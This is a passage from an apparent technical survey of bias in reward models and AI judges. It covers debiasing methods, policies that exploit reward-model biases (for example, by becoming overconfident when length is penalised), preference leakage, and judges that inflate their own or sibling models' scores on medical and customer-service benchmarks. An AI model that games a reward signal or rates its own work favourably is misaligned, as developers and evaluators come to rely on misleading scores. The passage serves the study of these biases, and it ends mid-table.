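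### Other ways to reduce bias

Later methods handle several features at once, but they also require the features to be specified in advance. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) changes only the weights $w$ that turn activations into a score. It learns a correction for each feature on a list that includes length, confidence and sycophancy. For a new dataset, it estimates which features influence the rewards most and applies the corrections for them, without using human preference labels.

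Across five reward models, this raised average accuracy by 8.3 percentage points on the hard part of RM-Bench, 6.9 on JudgeBiasBench and 18.0 on a set of human votes from Arena in which style conflicts with the preferred response. One reward model went from 20.3% to 56.1% on the Arena set. Such large gains are possible partly because the set contains only cases where following style gives the wrong answer. Liu and colleagues chose the strength of each correction to limit the loss of accuracy on ordinary preference data.

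*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* describes a method that finds neurons whose activity follows one of five surface features, including length and bold text, and fixes them at their median values. This affects less than 2% of neurons. Accuracy on RewardBench rose by less than 0.2 points for both reward models tested. On the hard part of RM-Bench, it rose by 1.9 points for one and fell by 0.8 for the other. The method made a larger difference when the smaller reward model labeled training data for a Llama 3 8B policy. The policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 41.9% with the method and 37.5% without it.

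A third approach is to retrain the reward model on counterexamples. Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs in which the rejected response had an exaggerated feature. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, mostly because of improvements on vagueness and jargon. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy, two features that the reward models had not favoured more than people did.

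None of these methods targets the style of a particular model. Retraining might be the easiest to adapt, since a developer could have a model rewrite rejected responses in Qwen's style. But a reward model trained only on such pairs might learn to penalise Qwen's style instead of ignoring it, so the developer would also need pairs where the better response has that style.

### When fixing one bias makes another worse

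Removing a bias can shift a policy towards something else that the reward model scores highly. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B with a Skywork reward model and subtracted a penalty for each token to discourage long responses. They compared three penalty strengths, with four training runs each.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
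| Average response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the responses, but the policy became more confident and much less accurate. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty was the cause. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the problem.

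Lamparth and colleagues explain that dropping expressions of doubt is an easy way for a policy to write less, because reward models tend to penalise them. The lower accuracy may have a separate cause. A policy that writes less may also reason less before it commits to an answer.

A small example shows how this can happen even if the reward for confidence stays the same. Suppose a reward model gives 0.4 points for each standard deviation of extra length and 0.2 for each standard deviation of extra confidence. In the starting policy's responses, the two have a correlation of −0.5, because longer answers contain more doubts. If both follow a normal distribution, training with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ shifts average confidence by

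$$\frac{0.2 + (-0.5)(0.4)}{\beta} = 0$$

The reward for length favors expressions of doubt, and this exactly cancels the reward for confidence. If a developer removes the reward for length, confidence rises by $0.2/\beta$, or one standard deviation when $\beta$ is 0.2. If length and confidence were unrelated in the starting policy, confidence would rise by the same amount with or without the reward for length.

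The side effect therefore depends on the policy, but standard benchmarks test reward models on a fixed set of responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score from a fixed set can always distinguish a successful fix from one that moves the bias elsewhere or does more harm than good, even if the true quality of every response is known. None of the 30 published works on reducing bias that they surveyed reported enough evidence to show that the fix had succeeded.

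The survey includes the method of removing one direction. The length correction improved the results of picking the best of 64 responses with four of the five reward models. The exception was the Ai2 model. Responses selected with it after the correction won only 46.2% of length-adjusted comparisons with those selected before.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a corrected reward model with at least two starting policies from different lineages, and reporting changes in the length, confidence and sycophancy of the policies' responses as well as their accuracy. Testing a fix for model-style bias would also require checking which style the policy moves towards. All three Skywork models gave higher scores to text typical of both Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, so a policy no longer rewarded for sounding like Qwen might start to sound more like Llama.

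## Training experiments with biased preference signals

If labellers choose one model's style in 60% of otherwise equal pairs, a reward model can learn to give that style a bonus of ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Training a policy on that reward can amplify this small bonus into a much larger change in the policy's writing. The amplification depends mainly on $\beta$, the strength of the KL penalty.

### How optimisation enlarges a small bonus

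Under the KL penalty, the best policy $\pi^*$ reweights each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. Take two equally good responses, A and B, where only A has the favoured style and so gets a bonus of $g$. Dividing one probability by the other gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\; e^{g/\beta}$$

When $g$ is ln 1.5, training multiplies the odds of the favoured style by $1.5^{1/\beta}$. The last column of the table shows the result for a policy that initially writes 10% of its responses in that style.

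| $\beta$ | Odds multiplied by | Share of responses in the favoured style |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 14% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 87% |
| 0.05 | about 3,300 | 99.7% |

At $\beta = 1$, a policy that started with an even mix of styles would end at 60%, matching the labellers. Smaller values of $\beta$ exaggerate the labellers' preference, and developers use them. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, used 0.1 for DPO, and Malik and colleagues used 0.05 for reinforcement learning. DPO has the same optimum as reinforcement learning here, so it can exaggerate a judge's bias in the same way.

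Training amplifies real differences in quality in the same way. At $\beta = 0.05$, one extra point of deserved reward multiplies a response's odds by almost 500 million. A bonus of 0.41 therefore can't make the policy prefer a response whose quality is more than 0.41 points lower, but when the gap is smaller, the policy nearly always prefers the response with the bonus.

### Why training stops short of the optimum

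A policy can only learn from the bonus when it writes in the favoured style. In a simplified policy with one adjustable number, the log-odds $\theta$ of using that style, the objective changes with $\theta$ at the rate

$$p(1-p)\,\big[g - \beta(\theta - \theta_0)\big]$$

where $p$ is the style's current share of responses and $\theta_0$ is the starting value of $\theta$. The bracket reaches zero at the optimum. The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest when the policy uses the style half the time. At a share of 1% or 99%, learning is about 25 times slower, so a policy that almost never uses a style may not pick it up, and one that nearly always uses it changes little more.

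Developers also stop training early. Malik and colleagues used a small learning rate that fell during training, then reported the best intermediate checkpoint.

Training in several rounds can push a policy further. If each round starts from the latest policy and uses it as the reference model, the penalty no longer pulls the policy back towards the original. Completing $k$ such rounds would multiply the odds by $e^{kg/\beta}$, the same as one round with a penalty $k$ times weaker.

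### How little biased data it takes

Zhang and colleagues studied general style bias, which is easier to create than a bias towards one model's style. They took preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, and removed those that contained bold text or lists. They then added a small number of pairs in which the two responses were identical except that the preferred one had such formatting. The table shows how often reward models trained on these mixtures chose the formatted version in 200 test pairs of the same kind.

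| Biased pairs added | Chose bold text | Chose a list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

A few hundred pairs were enough to create a strong preference. These pairs are unusually effective because formatting is the only difference between the responses and it always predicts the label. With a 60/40 split, the loss is lowest at a bonus of 0.41, but when one side always wins, increasing the bonus keeps lowering the loss. Biases in ordinary preference data are less one-sided, and a model's style consists of many habits, so a reward model would probably need more examples to learn a preference for that style.

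Zhang and colleagues then trained policies with reward models whose training data contained a slightly larger share of biased examples, between 1.4% and 2.1%. Their results therefore show that less than 1% biased data can bias a reward model, but not that so small a share can change a policy trained with that model.

In the first experiment, a Llama 3 8B chat model wrote five responses to each of about 59,000 prompts. A reward model picked the best and worst response to each prompt, and the chat model was trained on those pairs with DPO. Training increased its use of bold text and lists with every reward model, including the baseline, which had no pairs added to its training data. Bold text increased more when the reward model's training data included added pairs that favored bold text.

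They also compared a single round of DPO on 60,000 prompts with three rounds of 20,000, in which the policy wrote new responses for each round. The formatting bias was about as strong after the first round of 20,000 as after the single round of 60,000, and it grew in the later rounds. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, also produced more bias than the single round of DPO. The new responses may not be the only reason for the stronger bias, because the three-round runs also replaced the reference model each round and PPO started with a weaker KL penalty (0.01 instead of 0.1).

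Preference tuning can take a policy far beyond anything in its training data. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.2 3B, which normally wrote 5.9 bold sections per response, on examples with only two or three.

| Training | Bold sections per response afterwards |
|---|---|
| DPO, three sections preferred to two | 81.1 |
| DPO, two sections preferred to three | 1.1 |
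| DPO, both responses with three | 6.1 |
| Imitating responses with three | 4.4 |

Imitation moved the policy towards the number in the examples, while DPO moved it in the direction of the difference between the two responses, and the DPO loss has no target number at which to stop. Similarly, a judge that slightly prefers the more Claude-like of two responses could produce a policy that exaggerates Claude's habits.

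### Replacing the judge's labels with a rule

Geng and colleagues also tested whether labels from GPT-4o could be replaced by a rule that needs no judge, which is to always prefer the larger model's response. They compared the two methods on responses to the same prompts from Qwen 2.5 models with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-4o preferred the larger model's response in 80.5% of pairs. They then used each set of labels to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, a version of Ai2's Tulu model that has been trained on example responses but not yet on preferences.

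The policy's average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4 with the rule and to 62.9 with GPT-4o's labels. GPT-4o's labels gave a higher score on TruthfulQA (62.4 against 57.7), while the rule gave higher scores on maths (42.6 against 40.6) and AlpacaEval 2.

The AlpacaEval 2 result may show a policy learning a judge's bias. Responses from the policy trained on GPT-4o's labels were about 200 characters longer, and this benchmark corrects for length. Geng and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o preferred longer responses and that the policy learned to write them. They didn't test this, for example by balancing the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses.

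The rule removes the judge's preferences but can introduce model-style bias in another way. The 3B model wrote every chosen response and the 1.5B model wrote every rejected one, so any difference in their styles predicts the label perfectly. Pairing models from one family limits the problem, since classifiers have trouble telling sizes of Qwen 2.5 apart. If the rule had paired Claude with a small Llama model, the trained model could have learned Claude's style more strongly than it would from a moderately biased judge's labels.

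### Preference leakage

A judge can also influence a policy through training text that the judge or a related model wrote. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, call the model that learns from such text the student. If the student picks up features that the judge favours for reasons other than quality, the judge will give it an inflated score. They describe three ways in which the teacher, meaning the model that wrote the training data, can be related to the judge:

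- The teacher and the judge are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, through fine-tuning or training on its output.
- Both belong to the same model family.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each wrote responses to 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues trained a separate student model on each teacher's responses, starting from the base versions of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, which hadn't learned from another chat model's responses. The three teachers then judged pairs of students on AlpacaEval 2 and on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult questions.

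Let $w_{ij}$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of teacher $i$, and let $a_i$ be the average of the win rates that judges $i$ and $j$ give to that student. The leakage score is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{w_{ii}-a_i}{a_i} + \frac{w_{jj}-a_j}{a_j}\right)$$

For example, on AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o gave its own Mistral student a win rate of 55.1% against Gemini's student, while Gemini gave the same GPT-4o student 36.8%. GPT-4o's figure is 19.9% above the average of the two, 45.95%. The same calculation for Gemini's student gives 16.9%, and the leakage score is the average of these two percentages, 18.4%. When the students are evenly matched, the score equals the gap in percentage points between the win rates the two judges give the same student.

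| Teachers and judges | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Both judges read the same responses, so a difference in quality can't explain why they disagree. But the score combines the two judges and doesn't show which one is biased. Both comparisons with large scores included Gemini, and the score was close to zero without it. A bias in Gemini alone would produce this pattern. Li and colleagues also had three people compare responses to 100 of the AlpacaEval questions. Measured against these human judgments, Gemini favoured its students most, followed by GPT-4o and then Llama.

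Li and colleagues compared kinds of relatedness and training methods using only the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini. The table gives averages over the two benchmarks.

| Condition | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Teacher and judge are the same model | 23.6% |
| A student teaches a new student, same prompts | 19.3% |
| A student teaches a new student, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Judge from the teacher's family, same series | 8.9% |
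| Judge from the teacher's family, older series | 2.8% |
| DPO on the teacher's labels | 5.2% |
| Teacher's responses shown only as examples in the prompt | −2.7% |

The two "student teaches a new student" rows show that the effect survives an extra step of training. The new students learned only from text by the first students, yet the original judges favoured them almost as much. Weaker relatedness may not be the only cause of the low score for judges from an older series. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro were weaker judges, and random errors would have pushed both judges' win rates towards 50% and narrowed the gap between them.

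The imitation and DPO experiments used the teacher differently, so the table doesn't show that DPO is safer in general. In the imitation experiments, the student learned from responses the teacher had written. For DPO, the student first learned from human-written responses, and the teacher then only chose between two responses to each prompt. The DPO score of 5.2% therefore measures leakage through labels alone. On Arena-Hard, the score was 7.7%. On AlpacaEval 2, it was 2.7%, which is small enough to be sampling error.

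Li and colleagues also replaced part of the teacher's data with human-written text or responses from many models, keeping the total at 30,000 examples. The teacher's share of these mixtures ranged from 10% to 70%. The leakage score rose with that share, and there was no clear threshold below which leakage disappeared. Among Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 students of different sizes, the smallest had the highest scores. Li and colleagues suggest that small models mainly learn the features that recur most often, such as formatting.

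### Why leakage is hard to detect

Developers seldom publish all the sources of their training data, so an evaluator often can't tell whether a model has learned from a model related to the judge. Li and colleagues found that the three judges couldn't reliably recognise their own students' responses either, with accuracy between 30% and 53%, at about chance or worse. A small trained classifier identified which of the three students had written a response 82.4% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The teacher's influence is therefore detectable in the text, and a judge can favour it without being able to identify its source. This fits the familiarity hypothesis better than the idea that judges must recognise an author to favour its responses.

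To find out which features matter, Li and colleagues had Qwen3 8B rewrite the responses to remove one kind of feature at a time. For the students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the leakage score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% without the original style, 9.8% without the formatting and 11.2% without the wording. These reductions total more than the original score, so the rewrites must overlap in what they remove. Part of each reduction may also come from having Qwen rewrite both responses, which makes them sound more alike whatever the instruction.

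Li and colleagues found that several remedies did little to reduce GPT-4's bias toward responses from models trained on GPT output, such as Vicuna. Using human-labelled pairs that each included one such response, they measured how often GPT-4 chose the related model's response when people preferred the other, minus how often it made the opposite mistake. The difference was 17.8 points. Asking GPT-4 to reason first reduced it to 15.6, while a warning in the prompt and paraphrasing slightly increased it. Adjusting the scores using a separate set of examples reduced it to 7.3, but this requires knowing which models are related to the judge.

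### Reward models that share the policy's lineage

A close relationship between models makes evaluation less reliable in preference leakage, but it can apparently help in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used PPO to train the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with each of 17 reward models, then measured its average score on nine benchmarks. The starting policy scored 54.1. They also used the reward models to pick the best of 16 responses from the starting policy.

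| Reward models | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | Score, best of 16 | Score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 built on Tulu | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| 2 built on Tulu, trained only on Skywork's data | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| 3 built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| 3 deliberately poor ones built on Tulu | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |

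The best-of-16 scores come from a slightly different set of benchmarks, so scores are comparable only within a column. The Llama-based reward models were the most accurate and the best at picking responses, but they barely improved the policy in PPO. With the same preference data, learning rate and number of epochs, one Llama-based reward model produced a policy that scored 56.4, while two Tulu-based ones produced policies that scored 59.5 and 60.3, so better training data doesn't explain the Tulu-based models' advantage. The gap remained when Malik and colleagues reduced $\beta$ to 0.0325.

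"Different lineage" has a narrow meaning here, since Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both descend from the Llama 3.1 8B base model and differ only in their later training. Malik and colleagues left out Qwen-based reward models because it is complicated to use a reward model with a different tokenizer from the policy's. The comparison also covers only three Llama-based reward models and one policy.

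One explanation is that a reward model that shares the policy's lineage stays accurate as the policy changes. The best-of-16 results show that the Llama-based reward models ranked the starting policy's responses well. Their problems must therefore have appeared during PPO, as the policy's responses changed. PPO may have shifted the policy toward kinds of text that these reward models overrate.

Alternatively, a related reward model may favour the policy's existing style. Malik and colleagues found a slight preference for it, so a Tulu-based reward model might discourage the policy from moving away from Tulu's style. This would act like a stronger KL penalty and could preserve the policy's existing abilities, even though the rewards would be inflated. The preference would matter only when some responses were more Tulu-like than others.

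The scale of the rewards could also be responsible. If the Llama-based reward models gave larger gaps between good and bad responses, the same $\beta$ would be a weaker penalty relative to the rewards, and the policy would move further from its starting point. Reducing $\beta$ doesn't rule this out, because it weakens the penalty even more. Increasing it would be a more useful test.

Researchers could test whether matching the reward model to the policy matters by training a second policy, based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with both kinds of reward model. If the Tulu-based reward models still did better, they would simply be better suited to PPO. If each policy did best with its own kind, researchers could save responses from several points in training and check them against correct answers. Lower accuracy in only the unmatched reward model would support the first explanation. To test for a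 preference for familiar style, they could rewrite the responses to sound more like Tulu or more like Llama without changing the answers. A Tulu-based reward model that raised its scores for the Tulu-like versions would be rewarding style, though the first explanation could also be true.

### Models that judge their own work

When the policy is also the judge, its bias can influence what it writes next. *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu et al., 2024) studied self-refinement, in which a model writes a response, lists its errors and revises it. The model then scores the revision and keeps it only if the score is higher than the previous version's. Six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini, did this for up to ten rounds on translation, and some also did it on maths and on writing sentences with required words.

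Xu and colleagues measured bias as the model's score for its own response minus the true score. For Yoruba-to-English translations, scores ran from −25 to 0, where 0 is perfect. A graduate student scored 50 translations by each of three models before refinement and after ten rounds of it.

| Model | Bias before refinement | Bias after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 points | 14.6 points |
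| Gemini | 9.6 points | 17.6 points |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 points | 21.9 points |

The bias grew because the models gave their own translations higher scores while the translations did not improve. In one case, the correct translation was about mice that used to be diabetic and no longer were, but GPT-4 wrote that rats without diabetes had developed it. After two revisions, the error remained and the human score was still −11, but GPT-4's score for its own translation had risen from −11 to a perfect 0.

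These figures may reflect general leniency rather than self-preference, because Xu and colleagues didn't compare them with scores for other models' translations.

Keeping the highest-scoring version also causes overrating, even if the judge is unbiased. If a judge's scores are right on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points, it will overrate its top pick among 4 equally good translations by about 5 points on average, and its top pick among 32 by about 10. Xu and colleagues found a similar increase when models chose among several of their own translations. Llama 2 7B's bias was 8.8 points with one candidate and 20.9 with 32, and Mixtral's rose from 12.4 to 18.5. Having an unrelated model choose from the same candidates would show how much of this increase comes from selection alone.

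A test in which the models paraphrased another system's translations gives better evidence that they prefer their own style. GPT-4 and Gemini had underrated the original translations. Paraphrasing increased the bias in favour of the text for all three models tested, mainly because its quality fell while the models rated it as improved.

Translations improved from round to round when Xu and colleagues gave the models accurate outside feedback. This feedback came from a system that could see a correct translation but reported only the location, type and severity of each error. Model size also affected the bias, which levelled off after the fifth round in Llama 2 70B but grew steadily in the 7B and 13B versions.

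None of these experiments changed the models' weights. In a self-rewarding loop, a model trains on the responses it rated highest and then judges the next round, so the judge changes along with the policy. The familiarity hypothesis predicts that the bias could then accelerate. If the judge adds a bonus of $c$ times a response's log-probability, and each round uses the latest policy as its reference, the optimum after round $k$ for equally good responses is

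$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{k-1}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + c/\beta}$$

With $c/\beta = 0.5$ and one response initially twice as likely as another, the odds would rise to 2.8, 4.8 and 10.4 over three rounds. If a frozen copy of the starting model judged every round, they would rise only to 2.8, 4.0 and 5.7.

The training experiments described above don't test this prediction. Zhang and colleagues found that formatting bias grew over several rounds of DPO, but they used a separate, fixed reward model. In Li and colleagues' experiment, preference leakage didn't grow when they trained a second generation of students, but no judge selected the data for that training. A direct test would run the same self-rewarding loop with a frozen judge and with an updated one, and have people or unrelated models check response quality after each round.

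## Effects on benchmarks and practical evaluations

A judge's bias can change a decision when the bias is larger than the gap between the models. In recent tests on medical advice and customer service, biased judges mostly reordered models that were already close, but at least one would have picked a different winner.

### Scores on HealthBench

HealthBench scores models on medical conversations, adding or subtracting points for each rubric a response satisfies. Pombal and colleagues had twelve models write responses and judge every model's responses, then compared each judge's scores with those from a majority vote of five large models. They also subtracted the average gap between each judge's scores and the vote's, so a judge that is equally generous to every model shows no bias. The last column of the table shows how much each judge inflated its own score, in points out of 100, with this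 correction applied.

| Model | Score from the majority vote | Points added by its own judging |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.2 | +4.6 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 63.0 | −1.1 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.5 | +0.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 58.6 | −1.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 57.2 | −2.1 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 57.1 | −0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.8 | +1.5 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 51.7 | +0.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.0 | +1.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 47.7 | +10.9 |
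| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.0 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 39.2 | +2.6 |

GPT-5 was already first by 8 points, so its self-preference only widened its lead, to about 14 points. But a 4.6-point bonus would have moved most other models up, because it is larger than nine of the eleven gaps between neighbours in this ranking. Some of GPT-5's bonus may be deserved, because the two Claude judges also rated GPT-5 1 to 2 points higher than the vote did. But the vote included gpt-oss-120B, which is also a GPT model, and removing the GPT family from the vote made GPT-5's self-preference look slightly stronger.

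The weakest judge, Gemma 3 4B, produced the largest shift, 10.9 points. It agreed with the vote on only 71% of rubrics. It also lowered GPT-5's score by 12.5 points, so the two models were about level by its scores, and Gemma 3 4B rose from tenth place to fifth. Few evaluators would choose such a small model as a judge, so a shift of about 4 points better indicates the risk with a strong judge.

The Llama judges showed no self-preference in their error rates, even though Scout added 2.6 points to its own score. Scout wrongly passed 25% of the rubrics that its own responses had failed, compared with 31% for unrelated models. But its responses failed more rubrics than most models' responses did, so the lower rate still produced 6,330 wrong passes, compared with an average of 5,533 for each unrelated model. A lenient judge can raise the scores of weak models in this way without favouring itself.

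Pombal and colleagues also used a regression on about 212,000 verdicts to find which rubrics make judges overrate their own responses most. For rubrics about communication, the odds of a wrongly favourable verdict rose by an extra factor of 6.5 when the response was the judge's own, though this estimate is very imprecise (95% interval from about 1.1 to 38). The extra factor was 2.2 for emergency referrals, 2.1 for global health, 1.5 for complex responses, and only 1.08 for negative rubrics, which take points away for a fault.

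Pombal and colleagues conclude that subjective topics are especially vulnerable to self-preference. On HealthBench, however, judges showed no more self-preference on rubrics that check communication quality than on those that check accuracy, so subjectivity alone doesn't explain why some topics are more vulnerable.

### Ranking answers to doctors' questions

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested eight newer models on 620 clinical questions from practising US doctors. Each model answered every question, then ranked all eight answers, which appeared in random order and without names. The main measure is Answer Rank Bias. For judge $j$ and question $q$, it is

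$$D_{jq} = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{k \neq j} r_{kqj} - r_{jqj}$$

where $r_{kqj}$ is the place that judge $k$ gave to the answer by model $j$. If the other seven judges put an answer fourth on average and its author put it second, the bias is 2 places. Both terms describe the same answer, so differences in quality cancel out.

| Judge | Average place it gave itself | Average place from the others | Answer Rank Bias |
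|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

All eight judges favoured themselves, by an average of 1.22 places (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). They ranked their own answers above 65% of rival answers, whereas eight unbiased judges would average 50%.

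Terra's self-preference was enough to change the winner. An evaluator who used only Terra as a judge would have named it the best model. Terra gave itself an average place of 1.4, so it must have ranked itself first on at least 56% of the questions, which leaves every rival with an average of 1.56 or worse. The eight judges together ranked Claude Opus 5 first by a wide margin, with an average place of 1.9 against Terra's 3.4.

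Opus's bias of 0.97 was nearly as large as it could have been, although it looks moderate. The other judges already ranked its answers second on average, and Opus ranked them first almost every time. The ranking can't show whether Opus would have favoured weaker answers of its own as strongly as the GPT judges did.

The judges also scored each answer from 0 to 5. Terra ranked its own answers more than two places higher than the other judges did, but scored them 0.75 points lower, probably because it scores every answer strictly. Raw scores would have made Terra appear to underrate its own answers, although it had the second-largest bias in their favor.

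Judges favoured their siblings too. For each pair of models from one developer, Ansari and colleagues averaged the places that both models gave to both answers. These were 1.27 places better than the ones from the six unrelated judges. They say that this average can't separate self-preference from family preference, because it includes each model's verdict on itself. Combining it with the main result does allow a rough separation. Let $a$ be the advantage a model gives its own answer over what the unrelated judges give it, and $s$ the advantage its sibling gives. The two results are then

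$$\frac{a+s}{2} = 1.27 \qquad\text{and}\qquad a - \frac{s}{7} = 1.22$$

The solution is about 1.4 places for $a$ and 1.2 for $s$. On average, a sibling was nearly as favourable as the author, so most of the measured self-preference may be family preference.

Two changes to the prompt made little difference. When the scoring criteria were removed, the average bias on 100 questions was 1.26 places, so the criteria didn't cause the judges to favour themselves. When Ansari and colleagues labelled each answer with the name of the model that wrote it, the bias on 200 questions fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15. Chae and colleagues found that judges gave higher ratings to a selection labelled "your own", which seems to conflict with this result, but a model that sees "GPT-5.6 Sol" on an answer may not know that the name is its own.

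The bias was about half as large in simulated consultations. Each of the eight models played the doctor in 200 scenarios, with a Mistral model as the patient. The average bias was between 0.53 and 0.62 places, whether the judges saw two, four, six or eight turns. The bias may have been smaller because the same model wrote the patient's replies in every consultation, and those replies made up part of each text.

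Longer answers ranked higher, by about 1.3 places per doubling in length on the doctors' questions. A preference for length can't create Answer Rank Bias if all the judges share it equally, but it can if the judges that write long answers have a stronger preference.

Ansari and colleagues haven't finished comparing the rankings with doctors' judgements, so it is unclear which judges are right. A GPT judge might favour a GPT answer because both recommend the same drug, which might be the best choice. The result still matters for existing benchmarks because the two GPT judges had the largest biases, and a review that Ansari and colleagues cite found that OpenAI's models are the most common judges in medical evaluations.

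### Judging how models handle complaints

GPT-5 showed much less self-preference in a test on customer service. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026) had seven models reply to simulated customers complaining about airlines, hotels, shops and other services. Four models then scored the dialogues from 1 to 5 on how fairly the agent had treated the customer. Because some judges are stricter than others, Ng and colleagues put all four judges' scores on the same scale, then subtracted from each score the other three judges' average for the same dialogue.

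Each judge favoured its own dialogues more than any other model's. The advantage was 0.27 standard deviations for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.19 for Qwen3-32B, 0.15 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 0.09 for GPT-5. GPT-5 didn't favour older OpenAI models. It gave GPT-4o almost no advantage and underrated GPT-4o mini.

These biases did not change the top of the ranking. All four judges, including DeepSeek, ranked GPT-5 first and DeepSeek second. The choice of judge mattered more for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which averaged 3.11 and 3.10 across the four judges. Llama scored itself 0.19 points above Gemini, while DeepSeek scored Llama 0.19 points below Gemini, so an evaluator choosing between the two models could have picked either one depending on the judge.

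If GPT-5 favors its own style, the design may have hidden some of that bias. GPT-5 also played the customers, so every dialogue contained its writing, whichever model played the agent. A newer version can't fully explain why the bias was stronger in the doctors' questions, because GPT-5 itself overrated its own responses on HealthBench.

### How the choice of judge changes a comparison

Different judges can score the same responses very differently. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten models judge one another's answers to the 500 Arena-Hard questions. GLM-4-Flash gave its own answers a win rate of 34%, while the other judges gave them 18% on average. GPT-4o gave its own answers 26%, while the others gave them 42%. The paper reports these as relative differences of +90% and −38%, but both gaps are 16 percentage points.

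Awuni and colleagues measured how often changing the judge panel changes the winner of a single comparison. Their reference panel had one judge from each of four model families. When they used a panel in which one judge shared a family with one of the two candidates, 18.5% of the outcomes differed from the reference panel's (95% confidence interval 16.4% to 20.8%).

Family preference probably doesn't explain all of that 18.5%, because any change of judges alters some close verdicts. Dropping one family from the standard panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of outcomes. Using Gemma as the only judge changed 58.3%, mainly because Gemma tended to choose whichever response came first. A panel of the same size with no related judge would show how many changes to expect without family preference.

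Awuni and colleagues compare their average family lift of 6.7 points with the gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2 in May 2026. The lift was larger than eight of the nine gaps, and the median gap was 1.09 points.

The lift and the AlpacaEval scores measure different things, so they don't show that a different judge would reorder the top ten. AlpacaEval reports how often a judge prefers a model's responses to those of one fixed baseline model, after a correction for length. The lift compares a family's own judge with other judges, in head-to-head contests among four older open-weight families. A bias also reorders two neighbouring models only if it helps one more than the other, and if both came from the judge's family, both would gain. To test whether the order changes, judges from several families would have to rescore the responses behind the leaderboard.

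### What panels can and can't fix

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) proposed using several small judges instead of one large one. On Arena-Hard, GPT-4 ranked another version of GPT-4 second, while human voters had put it fourth. The ranking from a panel of Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 had a correlation of 0.92 with the human ranking, compared with 0.82 for GPT-4's, and the panel cost less than a seventh as much. Haiku and GPT-3.5 each reached 0.88 alone, so replacing GPT-4 with either one gave about two-thirds of the improvement.

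Averaging over a panel reduces the effect of each judge's bias. If one of five judges adds 5 points to its own responses, the average rises by 1 point. Giving every model family a judge cancels the biases only if all the judges favour themselves equally. In the medical rankings, GPT-5.6 Sol came fourth and Claude Sonnet 5 fifth when all eight judges voted. If each model's verdict on itself is left out, Sonnet moves ahead, with an average place of 4.5 against Sol's 4.7.

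Panels do less to correct errors that most of their members share. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* also compared its panel of nine judges with the best single member on each of its three text-inference datasets. The last column shows how accurate a majority vote would have been if the judges' errors had been independent.

| Dataset | Panel of nine | Best single judge | Panel with independent errors |
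|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | about 94% |
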